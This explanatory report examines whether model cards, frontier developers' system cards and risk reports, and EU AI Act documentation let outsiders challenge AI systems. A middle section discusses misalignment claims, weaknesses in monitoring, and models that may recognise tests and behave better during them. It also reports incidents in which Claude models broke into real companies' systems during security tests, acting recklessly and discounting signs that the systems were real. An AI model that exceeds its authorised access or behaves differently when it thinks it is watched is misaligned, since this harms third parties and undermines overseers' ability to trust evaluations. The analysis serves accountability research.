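For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested the card of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in tone, starting with ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in the field would understand the standard card or know how to act on it. Six blamed jargon. One called the kind of ethics statement found on such cards a "cop-out" because it amounts to admitting that there is some bias somewhere.

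The researchers then interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did after reading the standard card. Some thought it sorted texts in a general way, and one mistook the name of a dataset for the name of the model. Three of those who got it right were unsure of their answer. Half of the analysts wrote code every week, and several worked as data scientists or machine-learning developers. They were therefore more technical than most people who might want to contest a decision, such as welfare claimants, who would probably find the card harder to understand.

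The researchers' interactive card had plainer language, warnings about small samples, and a box where readers could type a sentence and see how the model classified it, which is a modest form of query access. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand. Everyone saw it second, after a demonstration, so they may have found it easier partly because they already knew the model. But the analysts' comments suggest that testing the model also helped. One liked not having to take the developer's word for whether the model worked.

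Readers could also mark the model's answer as wrong, and three analysts said this ability to contest results was important. But marking an answer only changed the label on the reader's own example. Nobody at the developer had to consider the objection, so this was not contesting in the full sense.

The analysts got less from the sections on misuse and ethics. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another first took "bias" in its technical sense, which is unrelated to discrimination.

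### Four barriers that outside critics see

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people who might use such documents on behalf of others. Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law and regulation, and nearly all were in the United States. Each described what questions an ideal document would answer, then read a real one aloud and commented on it. The choices included Google's model cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Meta's system cards. The interviewees saw four barriers to protecting people with these documents.

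The first problem is that interviewees thought companies chose the contents of model cards to suit their own needs over those of the people affected, with plenty about accuracy and little about how customers would use the model. Accuracy may not be the issue. One civil-society researcher remarked that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another read Meta's card for the Instagram feed, which gave only some of the rules for choosing posts, and suspected that the company had picked harmless ones. With the full list, this researcher could have named the rules that might harm particular groups, a specific claim that Meta could answer.

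The second barrier is selective publication. Interviewees feared that companies publish documents for their most presentable models but not for the ones that most need outside criticism. Company lawyers have a reason to encourage this, because a developer that lists a harmful use has admitted to knowing about it.

Interviewees also thought that policymakers rely too much on transparency. People can easily agree to demand it, but publishing a problem does not fix it, and readers may come to accept a harm because the company has disclosed it. One attorney read Microsoft's note on a tool for detecting sentiment and thought the tool's limitations were so serious that listing them did not justify selling it.

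The last barrier is that companies use documents to shift responsibility onto others. The Transparency Notes open by stressing the choices that "system owners" can make, and one interviewee would have preferred to read about the choices Microsoft had made. This complicates the case for the intended-use field, because the developer can avoid blame by citing the same list of excluded uses that the commenter can use against the newspaper for deleting their posts.

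These are the opinions of experienced people, and the study did not test whether the barriers stopped anyone from bringing a challenge. The interviewees may also have been milder than critics in general, because the researchers worked for a technology company and some of the people they approached refused to take part in research that it funded.

### A short card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025), by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether lay readers can find fault. Its card covers how an organisation uses a system, not just the model. It describes the system's benefits, its risks and the measures against them, its data, its models' accuracy, and where to report a problem.

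The researchers recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each person worked once with a card and once with a full impact assessment report, on two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Members of the public had to email the organisation using the system, either asking it to remove the system or thanking it, and give reasons. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

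| Members of the public | With the full report | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade for the email | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average number of arguments | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability score out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred this document | 30% | 70% |

Members of the public using the card got better grades than the developers and compliance experts using the report. A short, clear document therefore seems to help people who have to state a complaint. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, although the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

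Emails in the task scored well if they were specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about matters such as risks and benefits. The task did not measure whether anyone could find a fault. There was no known error to find, and the card already listed the risks, so a writer could do well by choosing from the list. A thank-you letter could score as well as an objection. Since the systems were invented, no organisation had to reply. The study shows that a card can help people put an objection into words, but not that the objection will be correct or that anyone will act on it.

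Rao and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which 115 people, including 37 media professionals, chose between two models for a media industry task. A clearer report on risks led them to argue better and choose more cautiously. The participants were choosing a model as a buyer would, but a person whom a model has already scored cannot choose another one.

### Patients and clinicians

Researchers have also shown documents of this kind to patients, mostly to learn what would make them trust an AI tool. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) ran online discussions with 42 American patients, 33 of whom thought that AI software needed labels. Some patients asked questions that could lead to a challenge, such as whether the trials had included people like them.

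Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) then built such labels for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* and interviewed 18 patients as they tried them. One label described an invented smartwatch app for detecting an irregular heartbeat, whose alarms are right 84 times out of 100. Several patients thought that was good enough to trust. Four wanted to know what a false alarm or a missed case would mean for them, which the 84% figure did not show. Many trusted the app more because the US regulator had cleared it, and some then seemed to stop examining it. A true statement about regulatory approval reassured those patients and discouraged them from looking for faults. The researchers had defined trust as willingness to adopt the tool and keep using it, so they were not looking for successful objections.

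*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from a European research network, reports that clinicians lack the training, the time and the information from manufacturers to check an AI tool on their patients' behalf. It also reports that model cards are not yet in wide use.

No published study appears to have measured whether reading a model card helps anyone challenge a model successfully. There also seem to be no comparable reader tests with benefit caseworkers, judges or councillors. A proper test would give lay readers the card of a model with a known fault, have them take their complaint to someone with the power to act on it, and count how often they identified the fault and got it corrected.

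### The reply that cards are for developers and buyers

A developer could fairly answer that this criticism judges model cards by the wrong standard. Most of the readers Mitchell and colleagues listed build, buy or regulate models, and they need the technical terms. The cards seem to serve them. *What's documented in AI?* found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, and *Learning From the Best* concluded that popular cards help practitioners understand, try out and cite a model. Lay people also rarely work alone. For example, a charity with a statistician could use a table of error rates that its clients could not read.

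The reply defends the jargon well, but it doesn't excuse missing information. The charity's statistician can do nothing with an empty field or a copied risk section. The original proposal was also meant to serve more than developers and buyers. Mitchell and colleagues promised affected people a route to remedies, and thought cards would suit proposed rules for analysing systems that decide on government benefits, assess employees or predict crime.

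Kawakami and colleagues report that documents technology companies designed for their own development work are becoming central to regulatory compliance, and that several American state bills would require developers and deployers to complete them. The public's inability to use a model card matters a great deal once a regulator accepts the card as proof of accountability to the public.

Some of the fixes would be easy. According to Puhlfürß and colleagues, IBM's FactSheets, a similar template for whole AI systems, already covers procedures for contesting and redress. A model card could cover them in a few lines, but that would help only if someone were required to deal with the complaints.

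## What can outsiders challenge in a frontier developer's system card?

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models usually accompany each new model with a system card, which is much longer than a model card. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Most readers have no decision about themselves to appeal, so they can instead contest the claim that the models are safe.

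### Who could check each claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend; AI that automates AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment takes up more than a third of the report, and Anthropic's argument about it rests on eight numbered claims. Each page count below runs from the page where a claim starts to the page where the next one starts.

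| Anthropic's claim, in plainer words | Pages | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models probably have no strong hidden abilities | 9 | Nobody outside, since a model might hide an ability from testers too |
| 2. Misalignment that Anthropic knows about will do little harm | 3 | An expert who can see the examples |
| 3. Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely | 12 | Nobody outside, since no agreed test exists |
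| 4. Severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations will do little harm | 2 | Nobody outside, for the same reason |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the problems in claims 2 and 4 | 10 | An expert who can inspect the safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the problem in claim 3 | Under 1 | An expert who can inspect the safeguards |
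| 7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough | 2 | Any reader who can name a missing threat |
| 8. There is little risk that somebody misaligned a model on purpose | Under 1 | An expert who can inspect training and security records |

By this count, about 60% of the argument concerns claims that no outsider can settle, and about a third concerns claims that an expert with access could check. Only two pages in 38 concern a claim that an ordinary reader could dispute from her own knowledge. Anthropic's staff can't settle claims 1, 3 and 4 either. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them.

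Some other statements in the report are easier to check. Anthropic lists the changes to its safety policy since its last risk report, including new thresholds for automated research and for biological weapons, and anyone can compare the old wording with the new. To support claim 3, it also argues that its experience with earlier models is reassuring. A reader could compare that with the incidents Anthropic has made public involving those models.

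Admissions are even more useful, because nobody needs to prove them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) highlighted Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against bioweapons misuse were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. A councillor or journalist doesn't need to know how such a filter works to ask how the filters stayed off for so long. Anthropic's document therefore does more than reassure readers, although the developer chooses what to admit.

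### What METR saw that the public did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has read more than the public text. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed none of their conclusions.

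Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The first reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

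Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This seems to be their most damaging criticism, because readers learn very little from the word "low" if Anthropic might have written it even when the risk was high.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

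*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its own research. In public, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

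The public sentence was not shown to be false. METR's own later estimate was also about two, and most of its team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. But only readers of the private version could see that the estimate was uncertain and very close to the limit that, according to the public version, Anthropic had not reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

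Outside access can also correct a developer's public record by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts its search had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident. Readers could not have discovered this incident from the July disclosure. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

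Readers who have only the public text should not assume that the missing evidence resembles the published evidence. In both comparisons, the public version was more reassuring. Two comparisons at one company cannot show how often this happens, and Anthropic at least let outsiders make them. Specialists without access have the same problem. Mowshowitz follows these documents closely, but the assessment in his detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, depends on presuming that Anthropic did not leave out the worst.

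A lay reader can't test Anthropic's monitoring, but she can quote METR's reviews and ask which examples changed the reviewers' minds and what Anthropic has done about those examples. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This objection is even simpler, and she could have made it herself, because most people can see why 16 employees are weak evidence about their own company's products.

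### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic's standard reasons for redacting text from a risk report are that it might help people misuse a model, or that it might reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justifies. The company's internal Stress-Testing Team can read the redacted passages.

A third reason for withholding evidence is that it could help other developers to speed up. METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, for this reason. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be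 ideal".

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to redact a description of how to get past a bioweapons filter, for example. The worry about other developers is harder to judge, because a method that speeds up AI research may be dangerous to spread but is also a valuable business secret. Anthropic decided for itself what to redact here, whereas in the Austrian phone-contract case the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets must let a court or authority decide what the customer may see.

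METR secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a modest concession, but it lets outsiders ask for specific evidence instead of complaining about secrecy in general.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then form their own views and judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that there are limits. METR did not publish its prompts or code from an earlier investigation into an incident at OpenAI.

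### What an average score hides

A model that scores 97% on one of the many tests in a system card may still be too unreliable for someone who needs it to be right every time. A lay reader may not realize this and take the score to mean that the model can do the task.

For example, suppose a model has a 97% chance of getting each try right, and its mistakes fall at random. Its chance of getting five tries in a row right is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%. Suppose another model always fails the same three questions in every hundred and always gets the rest right. It also scores 97%, and its score would stay there even if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. A reader cannot tell from the average which kind of model she is dealing with. This matters because she could learn to avoid the second model's failures, but the first model could fail on a question that it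 answered correctly yesterday.

The average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. If a model made most of its mistakes on images, someone using it to read photographed documents would see many more errors than the overall score suggests.

To challenge a test result in a system card, a reader needs to know how many times the developer ran the test, what counted as a pass, and how the results varied by type of question. Developers rarely provide enough detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure that it examined, the publisher had left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported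 the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

Reuel and colleagues propose a public record that traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a score of 0.994 on "MATH" for OpenAI's model GPT-5 comes from the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, within a collection of tests named after the firm Artificial Analysis. The record flags missing settings and separates a developer's own results from other people's. It also has a simpler display for policy readers. A councillor could use it to say that only the developer had reported a certain score, a specific claim that is easy to verify. The researchers interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists while designing the record, so it is still unclear whether people without that background can use it.

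### Safety cases

Some developers have begun to organise their documents as safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a system poses acceptable risk. The writer breaks that main claim into smaller claims and gives the reasoning and evidence for each one. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three arguments that safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. METR's October review can be read in these terms. The reviewers largely accepted the argument from inability and put much less weight on the other two.

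OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI had introduced them by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

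Anthropic's eight claims are laid out much like a safety case, which helps a non-expert to object because she can question how the claims fit together without judging the evidence for each. In claim 6, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned throughout. Its case on that danger therefore depends mostly on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four arguments for claim 3, but rates two of them as showing only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely".

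Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A reader with no technical training can therefore ask Anthropic which of the four arguments would survive if models do recognise tests more often. She might be wrong to suspect that several would fail, but the question is precise and Anthropic could answer it. An ordinary system card, with hundreds of separate test results, would have made it much harder for her to come up with that question.

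Someone must still be required to answer an outsider's objection. OpenAI's review takes place inside the company, and outsiders can't read a safety case that stays there. If the developer published it with the evidence redacted, outsiders could criticise its logic but not its facts.

Cotra doubts that verifying safety cases is the right priority. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do. Her objection is a good reason not to treat a tidy argument as proof of safety. But safety cases and outside investigations work well together for lay readers, who need a clear claim to challenge and evidence to challenge it with.

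### Holding a developer to its own promises

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and manage catastrophic risks. A framework could be easier to contest than a safety claim. To show that a developer broke a promise in its framework, a reader needs only the promise and a record of what the developer did. A system card might supply that record.

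California has given such promises some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a member of the public who found a violation would have to persuade that office to act.

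Much of the wording in companies' safety frameworks commits them to little, so there is little for them to violate. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined every company's best practices would have scored 54%, so the field's youth does not fully explain the vagueness. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, so a company could keep its commitment by considering a pause and then deciding against it.

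The study scored what companies had promised in their frameworks and didn't test whether they kept those promises. Companies have since revised the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

Developers may also keep their legal promises separate from their broader ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. This framework covers models the company has released, but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A reader who finds that OpenAI has broken a promise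 would first have to check which document contains it, because the law may not cover both.

Anthropic has faced a public complaint about a similar arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company for writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin objected that the framework contained no binding provisions on internal use, and that the latest version of the main policy had dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended both changes at length as necessary for flexibility.

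The published documents let Calvin say exactly what was missing and what had changed, and Amodei, who had the power to revise them, answered him. But Amodei had no duty to reply, and he stood by the documents. Calvin also scrutinises such companies as part of his job, so an ordinary reader might not get a reply.

Another of Calvin's complaints needed less expertise. Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. In its own assessment, Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. Anyone who read both statements could see that the letter had left out something important, although the two do not strictly contradict each other, since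 a model can act recklessly without having bad goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

A complaint under SB 53 could work the same way, by comparing a definite promise in a developer's framework with an admission in its system card or incident report. But the fines give developers a reason to make fewer definite promises. Developers would also have a reason to disclose less about what they did, unless the law requires that disclosure too.

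## What does the EU AI Act put in writing, and who may read it?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to document much that developers elsewhere disclose by choice. Its heaviest documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many that score people. Most of this documentation goes to regulators. If a bank turns someone down for credit, that person gets a notice, can ask for an explanation, and can search a public database. They may have to wait, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed most of these duties until December 2027.

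Suppose the loan applicant had gone to a bank in Vienna that bought its scoring system from a software company. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. According to *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but not systems that detect financial fraud. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own system would have the duties of both.

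### The documents behind one credit score

| Document | Who writes it | Who may read it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Software company | National authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Software company | The bank, and anyone who finds them in the EU database | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system, automatically | The company and the bank, and authorities on request | 2 December 2027 |
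| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Bank | The supervising authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Entry in the EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | Software company | Everyone | 2 August 2026, but doubtful |
| Notice that the bank uses a high-risk system (Article 26) | Bank | The applicant | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Bank | The applicant, if she asks | 2 August 2026, but doubtful |

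The two dates in 2026 are doubtful because the rule that defines "high-risk" does not itself apply until December 2027.

The software company assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration, so nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before the bank starts using the system. The European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Annex III list that involve an outside assessment body.

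The database entry contains the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and the signed declaration. It also includes the instructions for use, except for systems used in policing and migration. The instructions are the most informative document the applicant could read without asking anybody. They must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the input data it needs. If they included a warning that the system was unreliable for people with a single credit card, she could quote it to the bank.

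But she would first have to find the right entry. In its notice, the bank has to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, but Article 26 does not require the bank to name the system. The bank's use of the system will not appear in the database either, since only public authorities have to register as users.

The Act also gives the public a way to hold a provider to its advertising. It defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials and statements, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that advertised its system as suitable for every kind of borrower would find it harder to argue later that a bank had misused it.

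Most private companies do not have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but Article 27 requires this of those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must report the results to the authority. Public bodies must also put a summary in the database, but the bank does not have to show its assessment to customers. The Omnibus allows deployers to reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires, and it requires the European Commission's AI Office to design a questionnaire for the rest. These changes will save work, but the questionnaire may also lead deployers to give generic answers.

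The logs could matter most in a dispute about one decision, because they may record what the system did on the day it refused her. The company and the bank must keep them for at least six months. The Act gives her no right to see them, and if an authority asks for them after six months, they may already be deleted.

### What a challenger would want from the technical file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a long list of contents, and much of it, such as hardware and cybersecurity measures, would be no use to the applicant. Four items would help her or her adviser far more than the rest.

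The provider must state how accurate the system is for specific groups of people, and list foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination. This is probably the most useful item for a lay reader. If the file shows that the system makes more mistakes about recent immigrants, an immigrant the bank has refused has a specific reason to demand a review and does not have to prove the weakness herself.

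The next item, the design specifications, covers the system's general logic, what it optimises for, how much its different parameters matter, and the assumptions behind its main design choices, including assumptions about the people it will score. A reader could dispute an assumption such as "a short credit history means a careless borrower" without any statistics. The item resembles a functional specification, which describes in words what a program should do with each kind of input, but Annex IV does not require that much detail. A provider could describe the "general logic" with a page of rules or just a vague paragraph.

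Third, the file must contain test logs and test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A lawyer could use the signatures to identify whom to question. The logs might also include sample inputs with the system's outputs, which an applicant could compare with her own case. Finally, the provider has to describe the changes it makes to the system over time. If, a month after the refusal, the provider changed how the system counts old accounts, the applicant would want to know why.

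Even the full file would not contain details of her own case, such as her recorded income or her score. It would be useful for challenging a pattern of decisions or the provider's claim that the system works.

Smaller companies may fill in a simplified version of the technical documentation, and the Omnibus extended this option to firms somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. Eligibility doesn't depend on how many people a system scores, so a small company whose software screens millions of borrowers could use the simplified version.

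### Who can get at the file

The Omnibus restates the file's purpose in Article 11, which is to show compliance and to give authorities and assessment bodies what they need to check it. Neither the bank nor the applicant has a general right to the file. Article 78 obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain. Under the original Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, this duty has applied since August 2025, more than two years before the credit-scoring files have to exist. Whether a national freedom-of-information law could give access to an authority's copy is a separate question.

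Article 77 provides one indirect route, through public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. They may obtain any documentation kept under the Act if they need it for their work. Under the Omnibus, they must request it from the authority that supervises the system. The authority must provide it in accessible language, getting it from the company first if necessary. The European Parliament and Council add that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

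If the documents don't establish whether a system has broken fundamental-rights law, such a body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. That is the closest the Act comes to giving somebody on the applicant's side query access. The applicant would have to persuade an equality body to take up her case, and the body would have to keep the company's secrets, so she might learn the conclusion but little of the evidence.

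Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain under Article 85. The complainant need not be personally affected, so a charity or a journalist could do it. A complaint about a bank would normally go to the financial supervisor. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision, let alone a new decision on her loan. Complaining therefore falls short of contesting in the full sense. The Omnibus gives the AI Office four months to respond when a national authority asks it to investigate a system, but sets no such deadline for members of the public.

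Collective action may be more promising. One provision places the Act under the EU's rules on representative actions, which let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. The Omnibus made this provision apply from 27 July 2026. Groups that see many refusals could use it to challenge a pattern of them. They would still have to prove a breach, though, and much of the proof would be in documents they cannot read.

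### What the loan officer receives

If a loan officer at the bank makes the final decision, the Act treats that officer as a safeguard. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when it isn't working properly and overrule it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too readily. Article 26 requires the bank to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

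The officer's main document is the instructions for use. The provider has to include the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the officer may know less about its weaknesses than the authority does. The provider must also assess, in its technical file, which tools would help deployers interpret the output, but the officer sees only the tools. An officer who suspects that the system handles single-card customers badly could report this to the provider, but might have no figures to support the suspicion.

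The Omnibus has also relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to "support the development" of that knowledge and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still has a stricter requirement that overseers be competent, but it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank can satisfy the AI Act with a training course even if its loan officers cannot question a score afterwards.

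### General-purpose models

A company that develops a general-purpose model has separate duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation, including its test results, and show it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

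These rules do not require a frontier developer to publish the evidence behind a safety claim. A novelist could use the training summary the Act requires to ask whether the developer had copied her books, but a reader who doubts that the model is safe would learn almost nothing from it. That reader would probably learn more from a voluntary system card.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, formal enforcement began in August 2026. The Omnibus may also help outsiders by having the AI Office supervise most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would cover a chatbot sold by the company that trained it. The office can act on a complaint from the public, order the company to provide access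 to the system, and impose fines. It must publish its findings of non-compliance, including the company's name and the main content of the decision. Later challengers could cite such a finding without having to see the evidence.

### What applies now

*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by another law firm, Cooley, says the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay to those rules on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

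| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; confidentiality (Article 78) |
| 27 July 2026 | Representative actions by consumer organisations |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything not postponed, including complaints (Article 85), access for fundamental-rights bodies (Article 77) and, on its face, the right to an explanation (Article 86) |
| 2 December 2027 | Technical files, instructions, logs, human oversight, impact assessments and notices for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, hiring and welfare |
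| 2 August 2028 | The corresponding duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The applicant has a right to complain about breaches of the Act, but because of the delay, most of the duties she would care about do not yet bind the bank. A missing technical file, for example, is not a breach until the file is due.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that this exemption covers a whole type of system once a single unit is lawfully on sale. If the software company sold its first copy in November 2027 and the design stayed the same, a bank could buy another in 2029 without either of them taking on the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their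 design hasn't changed, but private banks have no final deadline. A bank and its customer could easily disagree about whether retraining a model on newer borrowers counts as a significant change.

One of the Omnibus's smaller cuts removes information from the public record. A provider can claim that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must still register the system and name the exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Authorities can request the full reasoning, but a charity that disagrees with the exemption now has to guess at it. Credit scoring should be largely unaffected, because systems that profile individuals cannot use these exemptions.

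### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only part of the Act that lets an affected person demand an explanation of her own case. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

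The right does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage a power grid, or in regulated products such as medical devices. Other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and data protection law provides something similar.

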